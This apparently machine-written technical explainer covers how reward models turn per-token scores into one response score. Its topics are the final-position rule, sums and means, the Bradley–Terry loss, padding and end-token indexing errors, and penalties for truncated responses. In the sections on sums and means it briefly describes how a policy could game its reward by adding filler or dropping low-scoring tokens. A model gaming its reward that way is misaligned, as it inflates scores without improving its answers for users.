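# How a reward model's per-token outputs become one score for a response or conversation

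## What a reward model outputs at each position, and why one number is needed

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number meant to be higher for responses that people would judge to be better. Developers train it on comparisons, in which a person (or another language model) has marked one of two responses to the same prompt as better. They then use it instead of a person to pick the best of several responses, or to supply the reward when they train a language model by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

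Most reward models for text are language models with a changed last layer. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or word fragments, and computes an output at each one. A reward model therefore returns 300 numbers for a 300-token response. But the person who made the comparison gave a single verdict on the whole response, and the later uses also need a single number. The function that reduces the 300 numbers to one is called the aggregation rule. The usual rule keeps the number at the last token and discards the other 299. Other rules sum, average or weight the numbers, or take the lowest. Scoring a whole conversation requires the same choice of rule.

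### From text to a row of scores

*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) includes one such row, from a reward model that scores summaries of Reddit posts. The prompt is a post followed by "TL;DR:", and the response is a summary that begins "Been with GF for" and ends "leave me alone?". The tokenizer splits "Been" into "Be" and "en", and the pipeline appends a special end token to mark where the response stops. The prompt and response enter the model as one sequence, so the score can depend on the post as well as the summary. A position is one token's place in that sequence.

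The sequence passes through a stack of transformer layers. At each position, each layer computes a vector from the vectors that the layer below produced at that position and earlier ones. A causal mask blocks later positions. Language models need the mask because they learn by predicting the next token, which they could otherwise copy from the input. In a reward model, the mask makes the output at each position depend only on the text up to that position, as Nikulkov points out in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026). In an example from Hugging Face's *The N Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2023), "he was quiet for a minute, his eyes unreadable", the number at "eyes" is a score for "he was quiet for a minute, his eyes" and would be the same if the text ended there.

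One pass through the network scores every prefix of the response, and the scores for the first k tokens and for the complete response are the same output read at different positions. *Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (2025) calls the first a "process reward" and the second an "outcome reward", and adds that a complete response also counts as a process.

The top layer outputs one vector per position, called the hidden state. In the 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model used in the earliest work in this line, a hidden state has 1,280 numbers, and the language model's output layer turns it into 50,257 scores, one for each token in the vocabulary. To get a reward model, engineers replace that layer with a head that has a single output. The head is usually linear. It multiplies the hidden state h by a learned weight vector w and adds a learned constant b, so the position score is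 s = w·h + b, with the same w and b at every position. Some heads are more elaborate. *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) describes a multi-layer perceptron (a small network with non-linear steps) on top of the last-layer output of Google's Gemini Nano.

For the last five positions of the Reddit summary, the row looks like this:

| Token | leave | me | alone | ? | end token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
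| Position score | −4.63 | −3.93 | −1.83 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The six scores that Huang and colleagues print from the start of the summary lie between −7.04 and −4.47. In all the responses they looked at, scores before the end token were almost always negative, regardless of which policy (the language model under training) wrote the response or which reward model scored it. The low early scores therefore don't show that the summary begins badly and then improves. Huang and colleagues treat the 0.65 as the only valid score in the row, and the reason lies in the training loss.

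### One verdict, one score

The standard loss comes from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons by Bradley and Terry. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives it as follows. Suppose every item i has a hidden strength pᵢ > 0, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Write each strength as an exponential, pᵢ = exp(Rᵢ), so that R can be any real number. Dividing top and bottom by exp(Rᵢ) gives

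P(i preferred to j) = σ(Rᵢ − Rⱼ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)).

Here R is the response score, the one number for a whole response. Training maximises the probability of the preferences that people actually expressed, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss

L = −log σ(R_chosen − R_rejected).

*Probing Preference Representations* (Huo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which an open reward model scores two responses to a prompt asking what mitochondria do in a cell. A short, correct response about energy gets 1.23, and a long-winded one about protein synthesis gets −0.92. The difference of 2.15 corresponds to a probability of about 0.90 that a judge prefers the short response, and a loss of 0.11. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 2.26.

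The formula takes one score per response, so it cannot use the scores at "alone" and "cell" separately. The comparison data has no labels for individual tokens either, because the labeller chose between two texts without marking any words. An aggregation rule therefore has to reduce the per-token scores to one before the loss can be computed. Even if people don't think of it as a rule, using only the last position's score is one way to do this.

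Because only the difference between the two scores in a pair matters, adding 10 to every response score changes nothing. Adding a different amount for each prompt also changes nothing, since both responses in a pair answer the same prompt. So if a response to one prompt scores 1.2 and a response to another scores 0.8, we can't tell from the scores which is better. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) shifted all scores by the same amount so that human-written demonstrations average zero, but this doesn't change the differences between prompts.

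The same paper also shows why scoring each response on its own is convenient. Labellers ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, and nine responses make 36 pairs. The reward model ran once per response, and the loss used that response's score in every pair that included it.

### What the response score is for

Testing the reward model is the least demanding use of a single score. The test measures how often the preferred response gets the higher score in pairs that the model did not train on; guessing would be right 50% of the time. The 6.9-billion-parameter model of Huang and colleagues reached 69% on held-out summary comparisons. Nikulkov's conventionally trained models reached 84% to 94% on held-out pairs from a different preference dataset, so the two results are weak evidence of which models are better.

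Several public benchmarks standardise the test. RewardBench, which Lambert describes as the first benchmark for reward models, pairs a better and a worse response to prompts on chat, safety and reasoning. RM-Bench pairs responses that differ by a subtle error and varies their style, to check whether style affects the score more than correctness does. JudgeBench pairs responses to knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code questions, where one response is objectively right. It was designed for language models acting as judges, but it can test a reward model just as well.

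Best-of-n selection uses the score without further training. A language model samples n responses to a prompt, the reward model scores each, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. As in the accuracy test, only the order of the scores matters.

In RLHF their size counts as well. The policy writes a response, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, typically proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adjusts the policy to make high-scoring responses more likely. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, maximise

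R(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)],

where x is the prompt, y the response, π the policy and π₀ the model it started from. The second term penalises drift away from π₀, with strength β. When *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) states that the reward typically arrives only at the final position of the output, the statement concerns where the policy receives its reward. Where the reward model's score came from is a separate matter: a developer could sum 300 position scores and still hand the policy the total at the end.

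### Combining scores and pooling hidden states

To produce one score, a reward model can either apply the head at every position and combine the resulting scores, or combine the hidden states into a single vector, an operation called pooling, and apply the head once. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) describes the pooled version, in which the network aggregates its hidden states into one "reward embedding" and the head predicts the score from it. People often use "mean pooling" for both operations, which is sometimes harmless.

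For an average and a linear head, it makes no difference. With m positions,

mean(w·hₜ + b) = w·mean(hₜ) + b,

because the multiplication by w distributes over the sum and the average of m copies of b is b. The same holds for any weighted average whose weights add up to one. It also holds, for any head at all, when the rule just selects a position, since it does not matter whether one selects before or after applying the head. Published code does it both ways. OpenAI's 2019 code, as Hugging Face reports, computes a score at every position and then keeps the last, while Lambert's sample code picks out the last hidden state and scores only that.

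Even for a plain sum, the two methods give different results. Summing the scores adds the bias b once for each of the m positions, which gives w·Σhₜ + m·b. Summing the hidden states first adds b only once, which gives w·Σhₜ + b. The difference, (m − 1)·b, grows with the length of the response, so it matters whenever the two responses in a pair differ in length.

With a multi-layer head, the order of scoring and pooling matters even when pooling is an average. Suppose the head's non-linear step replaces negative numbers with zero, and two positions have hidden states of −2 and 2. Scoring first gives 0 and 2, which average to 1. Averaging first gives a hidden state of 0 and a score of 0. A sigmoid at the end has the same effect, as Lambert notes for a model that predicts whether a solution is correct by averaging its raw per-token outputs and then converting the average into a probability.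 For raw outputs of −3 and 1, this gives 0.27, whereas converting each output into a probability and then averaging gives 0.39. Someone who reimplements a reward model with the order reversed will get different scores without an error message.

Taking the minimum of the per-token scores has no equivalent that pools the hidden states first, even with a linear head. The lowest score comes from one position, whereas a coordinate-by-coordinate minimum over hidden states mixes numbers from many positions into a vector that the network never computed.

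Library settings usually concern pooling. For one GPT-2 class, Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* lists options to take the last hidden state, the first, the mean, or the one at a chosen position. It associates the "first" option with BERT, which has no causal mask, so every position draws on the whole text. In a causal model, this option would be useless for preference training because the first hidden state depends only on the first token of the prompt. Both responses share that prompt, so their scores would always be equal.

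### Which positions the loss reaches

Training adjusts the network in proportion to the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes with each quantity inside it. For the score sₜ at position t, the chain rule gives

∂L/∂sₜ = (∂L/∂R) · (∂R/∂sₜ).

The first factor is the same for all positions in a response. It equals −σ(−Δ) for the chosen response and +σ(−Δ) for the rejected one, where Δ is the chosen score minus the rejected score. In the mitochondria pair, its size is only about 0.10 because the scores are already in the right order; if they were reversed, it would be 0.90. The second factor depends only on the aggregation rule. The last column below shows each rule applied to the five scores from the Reddit summary.

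| Rule | Response score R | ∂R/∂sₜ | R for the five scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final position | sₘ | 1 at the final position, 0 elsewhere | 0.65 |
| Sum | s₁ + … + sₘ | 1 at every position | −9.50 |
| Mean | (s₁ + … + sₘ) / m | 1/m at every position | −1.90 |
| Minimum | lowest sₜ | 1 at the lowest-scoring position, 0 elsewhere | −4.63 |

Under the final-position rule, the loss does not depend on the number at "alone". The loss still affects what the lower layers compute there, because the final position uses their outputs through attention. But the top-layer hidden state at "alone" feeds only the head at that position, whose output is unused. The number still changes during training because all positions share w, b and the layers below, but it has no target, so the −1.83 in the row is a by-product.

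Nikulkov tested how well scores at earlier positions rank responses by training six sizes of Qwen3 and one Llama 3.1 model with the Bradley–Terry loss on the final position only. Comparing the two responses in a pair by their scores at the halfway point gave the right order 48% to 60% of the time, against 84% to 94% at the end. Having only half the response to judge cannot be the main reason for this gap, because the largest model reached 88.9% at the halfway point when Nikulkov added loss terms for earlier positions. The two largest models trained on the final position only reached 60%, so a little information may leak into positions that the loss never targets.

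Summing or averaging sends a gradient to every position, but the loss constrains only the total. If one position's score rises by 1 and another's falls by 1, the response score and the loss don't change. A model trained on a sum therefore has meaningful totals, but its individual scores need not rate individual tokens. With a mean over 50 positions, each score receives a fiftieth of the gradient it would receive under a sum. Taking the minimum sends the whole gradient to the lowest-scoring position, and which position that is may change after the next update.

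A developer therefore cannot freely change the aggregation rule after training. The −1.90 in the table averages five numbers, but the loss used only one of them. A developer who wants to average position scores should train with the average or give each position its own target. What Lambert calls an outcome reward model takes the second approach. At every token, it learns to predict whether the solution will turn out correct, with the same label copied to each position. Every position then has its own term in the loss, and aggregation is needed only when someone uses the model.

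### Where the final-position rule came from

The convention of keeping only the last score goes back to OpenAI's first experiments with human feedback on language models. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) asked labellers to choose the best of four continuations and trained with a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry loss. Their reward model applied a linear function, with random starting weights, to the language model's final hidden states. In the style tasks, every text had a 64-token prompt and a 24-token continuation, so the code produced 88 scores per text, and the last one, which it kept, was always the 88th.

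Stiennon and colleagues applied the design to summaries of varying length, so their code had to find the end of each one. According to Hugging Face's 2023 reconstruction, the 2020 code reads the score one position before the end token, but Huang and colleagues say it reads the score at the end token, which is where they read it themselves. Stiennon and colleagues state that the model rewards only entire summaries, never intermediate steps. Ouyang and colleagues then used the same kind of reward model for InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. They treat each response as a single action, so an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one reward.

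Using the score at the final position is a natural choice because, under the causal mask, it is the only score that can depend on the whole response. Early responses were short, so this rule discarded only 23 scores per response in the 2019 style tasks and fewer than 50 for a summary. For a response of several thousand tokens, the same rule discards thousands of scores.

Scoring from the final token is still the default. Lambert describes the standard architecture as a linear head on the hidden state of the last non-padding token (padding is the filler that brings texts in a batch to equal length), and reports that alternatives are less common in open tooling. Huo and colleagues define their reward models the same way in late 2025, and Nikulkov's paper of April 2026 treats final-token scoring as the standard practice to improve on. In the Transformers library, a 2026 change recorded in SemanticDiff's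 *Fix left-padding token selection in `BioGptForSequenceClassification`* moved the last of the decoder classification heads to code that finds the final non-padding token whichever side the padding is on.

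## Reading the score at the final position

The default rule needs only a few lines of code, but most mistakes in those lines produce a plausible number instead of an error message. For a batch of preference pairs, the procedure runs as follows:

1. Format each prompt and response with the chat template, the pattern of markers that shows where each speaker's turn starts and stops.
2. Append the end token if the template hasn't already added one, and convert the text to token ids.
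3. Pad the shorter sequences to the length of the longest, because the hardware processes a batch as a rectangular array. Build an attention mask with a 1 for every real token and a 0 for every padding token.
4. Run the network and find the last index in each row where the mask is 1.
5. Take the position score at that index as the response score.
6. Put the chosen and rejected scores into the Bradley–Terry loss.

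*Reward Modeling*, Hugging Face's documentation for the reward trainer in its TRL library, gives an example in which "The sky is" continues with "blue." in the chosen answer and "green." in the rejected one. Changing the rejected answer to "green most days." makes the two responses differ in length. The table counts each word and full stop as one token, and its scores are invented.

| Index | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
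| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chosen, token | The | sky | is | blue | . | end | pad | pad |
| Chosen, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Chosen, score | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.5 | −0.9 | 0.3 | 1.4 | −0.2 | −0.4 |
| Rejected, token | The | sky | is | green | most | days | . | end |
| Rejected, mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejected, score | −3.1 | −2.8 | −2.5 | −1.6 | −1.9 | −1.2 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

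The first three scores are the same in both rows because the rows begin with the same tokens. The network's outputs at the two padding positions are meaningless. The chosen row's mask adds up to 6, so its last real token is at index 5 (indices start at 0) and its response score is 1.4. The rejected row's mask adds up to 8, so its last real token is at index 7 and its score is 0.6. The difference of 0.8 corresponds to a preference probability of 0.69 and a loss of 0.37.

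If the code took the last column of both rows instead, it would compare −0.4 with 0.6. The loss would be 1.31, and training would adjust the model to correct a ranking that was already right.

### What the rule offers and what it costs

The main argument for the rule, and the reason it was adopted, is that only the final position can draw on the whole response. The end token adds the information that the response is over. The score at the full stop after "blue" is the same whether the response stops there or continues for another page.

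The rule also has no explicit length term. Adding ten tokens moves the position that the code reads, whereas in a sum it would add ten terms to the score. The score can still depend on length, because the hidden state can encode how long the response is. If labellers favour longer answers, the network can reduce its loss by using that information. In the summary comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, the median preferred response had 32 tokens and the median rejected one had 30, so a model could learn a slight tilt towards length.

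Reading the score at the final position needs no parameters beyond the head, and standard tools can load the resulting model. OpenRLHF, an open-source framework for RLHF, recommends naming the head "score" so that Hugging Face's ordinary sequence-classification class can load it. Some developers save memory by freezing the language model and training only small added modules, called adapters. The head may then keep its random initial weights unless they list it among the parts to train, which Hugging Face strongly advises when the starting point is an ordinary language model.

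The drawback is that one hidden state must contain everything the score depends on. A 2,000-token answer may contain an arithmetic slip in its second paragraph and a good correction in its ninth. The attention layers must carry information about both to the final hidden state, and both must affect its component along w, the single direction the head measures. Pooling hidden states from many positions is one way to address this, and a later section compares the two methods. Scores at earlier positions can't replace the final score, because they rank responses poorly unless training targets them.

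Relying on one position also makes the rule sensitive to indexing errors. An off-by-one error returns the output from a different position as the score, whereas accidentally including one padding token in a mean over 300 positions barely changes the result.

### Padding and end tokens with the same id

Many tokenizers for this kind of language model have no padding token. As Huang and colleagues explained in 2023, pretraining joins documents end to end and cuts them into chunks of equal length, so it never needs padding. The common workaround is to use the end token as the padding token too. As of 2026, TRL's reward trainer still does this when the tokenizer has no padding token.

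In their 2024 paper, Huang and colleagues advise against the workaround and add a separate padding token. Fine-tuning code leaves padding out of the loss, so if the padding and end tokens share an id, it also leaves out the end token, and the policy never learns to stop. They report that models trained this way often keep producing summary text. With separate tokens, their final models always learned to finish with the end token.

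The shared id can also shift the position at which code reads the reward. Huang and colleagues find the end token by locating the first padding token and stepping back one. In the worked example, a shared id would make the chosen row end in three identical tokens. This rule would take the one at index 5 for the first padding token and read the score at index 4, the full stop. In the rejected row, it would read the score at index 6. The scores would become 0.3 and 0.1, and the loss would rise from 0.37 to 0.60. The chosen response would still score higher, so a test of ranking accuracy might not reveal the error. If the training code has the same fault, the reward model learns to score the last ordinary token, before the end token that distinguishes a finished answer from an unfinished one.

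This problem is worse in conversations. In OpenRLHF's example of a formatted chat, an end token follows the assistant's first reply. A search for the first "padding" token from the start of the row would stop there and miss the rest of the conversation. A 2024 script by the GitHub user vwxyzjn, whose account also hosts the code of Huang and colleagues, starts the search after the prompt, so it skips earlier turns.

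The same confusion caused a bug in the Transformers library, which compared the last token with the padding id to warn users about right-padded prompts. For Qwen3, whose padding token shares an id with another special token, the warning appeared even when nothing was wrong. The 2026 change *Fix false positive right-padding warning for decoder-only models in pipeline* makes the library use the attention mask when there is one. A reward model's code should do the same, with a mask that records which tokens the padding step added. To check for the error, a developer can compare the padding and end token ids, then decode the token at the index the code reads for a few dozen responses. Each decoded token should be the end token.

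### Left and right padding

Text generation needs padding on the left, so that each new token directly follows the last real token of the prompt. Preference training usually pads on the right, so a single RLHF run contains both layouts. Huang and colleagues trained their reward models on 638-token rows padded on the right. During PPO, they padded each prompt on the left to 512 tokens and added a 53-token response, so the reward model received 565-token rows that could have padding at both ends.

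Some of the usual ways of finding the final position fail in some layouts. The table shows which token each one selects in the chosen response from the worked example. The last column assumes that another prompt in the batch is one token longer, so the row reads: pad, The, sky, is, blue, full stop, end, pad, pad.

| How the code finds the index | Padding on the right | Padding on the left | Prompt padded left, response padded right |
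| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Last column | pad | end | pad |
| Sum of the mask, minus 1 | end | blue | full stop |
| First padding token in the row, minus 1 | end | end | pad |
| First padding token after the prompt, minus 1 | end | end | end |
| Largest index where the mask is 1 | end | end | end |

The third method gets the left-padded row right by luck. The first padding token is at index 0, so subtracting 1 gives −1, which in Python refers to the last element. In the mixed layout, the same index selects a padding token.

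Lambert's sample code sums the mask to find the end token, so it is correct only when padding is on the right. If a row has p padding tokens on the left, the sum points p places before the end token. In the worked example p is 2, so the code reads −0.9 at "blue", compares it with 0.6, and computes a loss of 1.70. The last classification head in the Transformers library to use this kind of index had the same fault until mid-2026, and the commit message recorded by SemanticDiff describes its outputs as "silently wrong".

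If padding causes the score to be read at the wrong position, a response's score depends on what else is in the batch. The longest row has no padding and gets the right score, while a shorter row is read at a position that is off by the difference in length. vwxyzjn's script tests for this by scoring the same texts with padding on the right, with the prompt padded on the left, and in a smaller batch, then printing the three sets of scores side by side.

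Small differences are normal. For their 6.9-billion-parameter reward model, Huang and colleagues measured an average difference of about −0.0005 between the two padding methods. Large errors of opposite sign can cancel in an average, so the largest absolute difference is a safer figure to watch.

With left padding, the code needs correct position numbers as well as the correct index, because the network also receives a number for each token's place in the text. If the code counts from the start of the row, "The" is at place 2 instead of 0. vwxyzjn's script takes the running total of the mask and subtracts the mask. For the left-padded row, the mask 0, 0, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 gives places 0, 0, 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, so the real tokens count from zero, as they did with right padding.

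Frameworks differ in which side they pad. OpenRLHF's example for scoring with a trained reward model takes left-padded input and reads the last column. According to NVIDIA's *Padding in NeMo RL*, NeMo RL pads on the right for all tensor operations and has a function to verify that a batch is padded this way. If a batch is padded for one framework but scored with the other's indexing, every row shorter than the longest gets a wrong score.

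### Responses that stop before the end token

A response cut off at the token limit has no end token. When its row also has no padding, the code of Huang and colleagues reads the score at the last token. They call this reward undefined because the loss trained only the scores at end tokens. In their models, scores before the end token are mostly negative, so reading one often penalizes the cut-off response. It doesn't always do so, since the question mark near the end of the Reddit summary had a positive score.

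Huang and colleagues call their remedy the "EOS trick". They sample 53 tokens, replace everything after the first end token with padding, and score the result, but assign −1 to any response that has no end token. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues similarly gave a fixed −1 to continuations that lacked a full stop in the right range. Huang and colleagues suspect that Stiennon and colleagues did the same in 2020, because the released model always finished its summaries within 48 tokens.

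The constant score for unfinished responses gives every response a defined reward and is meant to discourage running on. Whether a constant of −1 is a penalty depends on how other responses score. Huang and colleagues print several summaries of one Reddit post with scores from a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model. A finished summary from the model before PPO scores −3.42, and the human-written reference scores −1.66, so an unfinished summary given −1 would score higher than both. The summary from the PPO-trained model scores 2.87, and compared with that, −1 is a penalty. To discourage unfinished responses from the first update, the constant needs to be lower than the starting policy's finished responses usually score.

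These results come from 2024, from summaries of at most 53 tokens and models of up to 6.9 billion parameters. Current libraries handle the problem in other ways. TRL subtracts a fixed amount from the score, according to Hugging Face's *PPO Trainer*, and its example commands set the amount to 1. OpenRLHF has a coefficient for responses that hit the length limit: a value between 0 and 1 multiplies the reward, while a negative value replaces it. Applied to two cut-off responses whose last tokens happen to score −4 and 2, the options give these rewards:

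| Treatment | Last token scores −4 | Last token scores 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | −4 | 2 |
| Replace with −1, as Huang and colleagues do | −1 | −1 |
| Subtract 1, as in Hugging Face's examples | −5 | 1 |
| Multiply by 0.5, an option in OpenRLHF | −2 | 1 |
| Replace with −0.5, an option in OpenRLHF | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Multiplying makes a negative reward less negative, so the first response gains from being cut off. Multiplying suits rewards that never fall below zero, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, but Bradley–Terry scores can be positive or negative. Subtracting always lowers the reward, but the result still includes the undefined number. Replacing the reward with a constant removes that number, so only the choice of constant matters.

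OpenRLHF also offers a gradual penalty that begins shortly before the limit. With a limit of 1,024 tokens and a buffer of 128, the penalty applies to responses longer than 896 tokens. This gives the policy a training signal before its responses reach the limit, but it also reintroduces an explicit length term, which the final-position rule had avoided.

TRL's mid-2026 documentation lists the PPO trainer under "experimental". By default, the trainer applies no penalty for a missing end token, sets no stop token, and limits responses to 53 tokens, the same length as in the 2024 summary experiments. Someone who trains a chat assistant with these defaults would be scoring fragments of responses. Hugging Face recommends turning the penalty on. The trainer also logs the number of end tokens generated. If that number is well below the number of responses, many of the scores come from positions that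 the loss never trained.

Preference data can also lose its end tokens if the code truncates long texts. TRL's reward trainer avoids this by dropping any pair in which either sequence exceeds a limit, which is 1,024 tokens by default. A reward model trained with that default is trained only on sequences of up to 1,024 tokens, including the prompt, so its score at the end of a 3,000-token answer is an extrapolation.

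### A different template, or a neighbouring token

A chat template determines which tokens surround the response, and often which token comes last. Some templates put a line break after the marker that closes the assistant's turn, so the last non-padding token is the line break. Many can also open a new assistant turn so that the model can generate a reply. If that option stays on during scoring, the last token is part of the opening of an empty reply. In both cases the index procedure correctly finds the last non-padding token, but the reward model may never have been trained to score that token.

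Mismatches are easy to create because libraries apply templates under different conditions. TRL's reward trainer applies the template automatically when the data is a list of messages, but doesn't apply it to plain text. OpenRLHF applies it when the user sets a flag. The example in *Reward Usages*, a page in the documentation for the inference engine vLLM, passes a bare string to the reward model. Anyone who adapts that example for a model trained on formatted conversations has to apply the template first.

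A single space can change how a tokenizer splits the word after it, so Huang and colleagues put a space before every response and none after "TL;DR:". Checking only the text may miss such a difference. A safer check is to run one conversation through both the training code and the scoring code, then compare the two lists of token ids backwards from the last token.

The simplest of these errors is reading the score one token before or after the intended one. One reason it persists is that the correct token is set by convention, as the conflicting accounts of OpenAI's 2020 code show. Huang and colleagues think that other special tokens would work just as well as the end token, and cite a remark by Andrej Karpathy that OpenAI's newer systems read the reward at a token reserved for it. The score should be read at the same token in training and in use. In the Reddit summary, a mismatch of two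 places would have moved the score by about 2.5. An auditor can print the last five tokens with their scores and check whether the training code and the deployed code use the same one.

### One score or all of them

When an inference engine serves the reward model, the choice of position can depend on a setting. In vLLM's mid-2026 documentation, the "classify" task returns a single result for the sequence, and "token_classify" returns one for every token. The documentation lists Skywork's V2 reward models under "classify", and InternLM2's reward models and Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B under "token_classify". For models under "token_classify", the caller has to select the result at the final position.

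The meaning of these settings has changed. In an older version of the documentation, vLLM's "reward" task returned outputs for all positions by default, while "classify" returned the last position's output after a softmax, which turns a set of outputs into probabilities. The newer version marks the separate reward function as deprecated in favor of naming one of the two classification tasks. Code written for the old default may therefore receive one number instead of a score for every position.

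When vLLM converts a model that is not on its supported list, it applies a softmax to the last token's output by default to get class probabilities. With a single output s, the softmax is exp(s)/exp(s), which equals 1 for every response. A sigmoid would preserve the order of the scores, so best-of-n would still pick the same response, but it would shrink the differences that PPO depends on. Scoring one good and one very bad response exposes both problems. The engine is not returning the raw score if the two results are identical, or if both lie between 0 and 1 when the training code produced values such as −3.4 and 2.9.

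## Summing, averaging and taking extremes of token scores

Instead of reading one score, a developer can combine all m position scores s₁, …, sₘ by taking their sum, mean, maximum or minimum. The maximum and minimum are awkward to train with because only one token per response receives a gradient. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Preference-grounded Token-level Guidance for Language Model Fine-tuning*, used smooth versions that send some gradient to every token:

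soft maximum = τ · log[exp(s₁/τ) + … + exp(sₘ/τ)]

soft minimum = −τ · log[exp(−s₁/τ) + … + exp(−sₘ/τ)]

The constant τ is a temperature, which Yang and colleagues write as β and set to 2. As τ approaches zero, the formulas approach the true maximum and minimum. Larger values spread the gradient more evenly over the tokens.

### One pair under every rule

In an invented example, a reward model scores the tokens of two responses to the same prompt. Response A has four tokens, with scores 0.6, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.6. Response B has eight, with scores 0.4, 0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.8.

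| Rule | A | B | Preferred |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Final position | 0.6 | 0.8 | B |
| Sum | 2.4 | 3.2 | B |
| Mean | 0.6 | 0.4 | A |
| Maximum | 0.7 | 0.8 | B |
| Minimum | 0.5 | 0.1 | A |
| Soft maximum, τ = 2 | 3.37 | 4.57 | B |
| Soft minimum, τ = 2 | −2.17 | −3.77 | A |

B scores higher under the final-position and maximum rules, which both use its last token, and under the sum, because it has twice as many scores to add. A scores higher under the mean and the minimum because its scores are steady, with no low point. The table can't show which response is better, since a trained model's scores are meaningful only under the rule it was trained with.

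The choice of rule also affects training. Suppose the labeller preferred A. Under the sum, A is behind by 0.8, the Bradley–Terry loss is 1.17, and the gradient pushes each of A's scores up and each of B's down with a strength of 0.69. Under the mean, A is ahead by 0.2, the loss is 0.60, and the push is 0.11 on each of A's scores and 0.06 on each of B's, so a token in A, the shorter response, has twice the influence of a token in B.

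The code has to exclude padding positions before applying any of these rules. Setting their scores to zero works for a sum but not for a maximum or minimum, because if all the real scores are negative, for example, a padding zero becomes the maximum. The code should fill padding with minus infinity for a maximum and plus infinity for a minimum. For a mean, it should divide the sum by the number of real response tokens instead of the width of the padded row.

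Including prompt positions in a sum doesn't affect the comparison between two responses, because both totals change by the same amount, but including them in a mean can change the ranking. With a 20-token prompt whose positions all score zero, A's mean becomes 2.4/24 = 0.100 and B's becomes 3.2/28 = 0.114, so B now ranks higher. As the prompt gets longer, the two denominators differ less proportionally, and the mean behaves more like a sum. With a maximum or minimum, one extreme score in the prompt can become the score for both responses, leaving them tied.

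### What extra tokens do to a sum and a mean

When all the scores are positive, every extra token raises the sum. If A's text were repeated and the repeated tokens got the same scores, its total would rise to 4.8 and put it ahead of B without adding any information. Short responses have the advantage when all the scores are negative, because every extra token lowers the sum.

Whether scores are positive can depend on an arbitrary constant. Subtracting 0.5 from every score in the pair gives A a sum of 0.4 and B a sum of −0.8, so A now has the higher sum. The rankings under the other rules in the table stay the same.

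In a linear head, that constant is the bias b. Under the final-position rule, b cancels when the loss subtracts one response score from the other, so training never adjusts it. Under a sum, b contributes (m_chosen − m_rejected) · b to the difference, and the gradient is

∂L/∂b = −σ(−Δ) · (m_chosen − m_rejected),

where Δ is again the chosen score minus the rejected score. If the chosen response is longer, this gradient raises b, and if it is shorter, it lowers b. The bias becomes a learned price per token. In the summary comparisons that Huang and colleagues used, preferred responses tended to be slightly longer, so a model trained on sums would probably begin by raising b.

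A positive score per token can help the reward model predict what labellers choose if they prefer longer answers. It becomes a problem once a policy is trained to maximise the score, because the policy can raise its reward by adding filler, up to its token limit, as long as filler gets a positive score.

Restricting scores to the range from 0 to 1, as Yang and colleagues do, makes this worse in one respect, because no token can lower the sum. They trace the use of sums to imitation learning in robotics, where the robot is supposed to stand or walk for as long as possible. A total that grows with time suits that goal, but a longer summary isn't necessarily a better one.

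Averaging stops length alone from changing the score. If A's text is repeated with the same token scores, its mean stays at 0.6. But adding tokens that score below the mean lowers it, even if their scores are positive. Appending four tokens that score 0.2 each lowers A's mean to 0.4 and raises its sum to 3.2, so A ties with B under both rules. A correct answer followed by harmless but dull caveats can therefore get a lower mean than the answer alone.

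A policy trained on the mean can also raise its score by leaving out tokens that score below the mean, even useful ones. Deleting A's weakest token, which scores 0.5, raises A's mean to 0.63. In a long response, a single bad token has little effect on the mean. If one of 300 tokens drops from 0.6 to 0, the mean falls by 0.002.

This arithmetic treats each score as a fixed rating of one token, but a trained network's scores may not work that way. After an error at token 100 of a 300-token response, the network could lower all 200 scores that follow. If each fell by 0.3, the mean would fall by 0.2. Training on the mean allows the network to learn this behavior but doesn't require it.

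### A comparison of four rules from 2023

Yang and colleagues compared the sum, mean, soft maximum and soft minimum of token scores on two tasks. Their models had well under a billion parameters, and they used automatic metrics in place of human preferences. The results are therefore mainly of historical interest, though they still show what such a comparison has to separate.

Their reward model gives each token a score between 0 and 1. Instead of pairs, it learns from K sampled responses ranked from best to worst. With response scores R₁, …, R_K in that order, the loss is the negative logarithm of

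P = ∏ₖ exp(Rₖ) / [exp(Rₖ) + exp(Rₖ₊₁) + … + exp(R_K)].

The first factor is the probability of picking the best of the K responses, the second is the probability of picking the second-best from the rest, and so on. With response scores of 2, 1 and 0, the factors are 0.67, 0.73 and 1, which gives P = 0.49 and a loss of 0.72. With K = 2, the formula reduces to the Bradley–Terry loss.

They also multiply the mean and both soft extremes by C, the average length of the K responses, to keep these rules on a similar scale to the sum and reduce the need to retune training settings. Without a factor like this, means of scores between 0 and 1 could differ by at most 1, so the model's probability for the preferred response in a pair could never exceed about 0.73, however clear the preference. All the responses in a comparison share the same C, so it doesn't affect their order.

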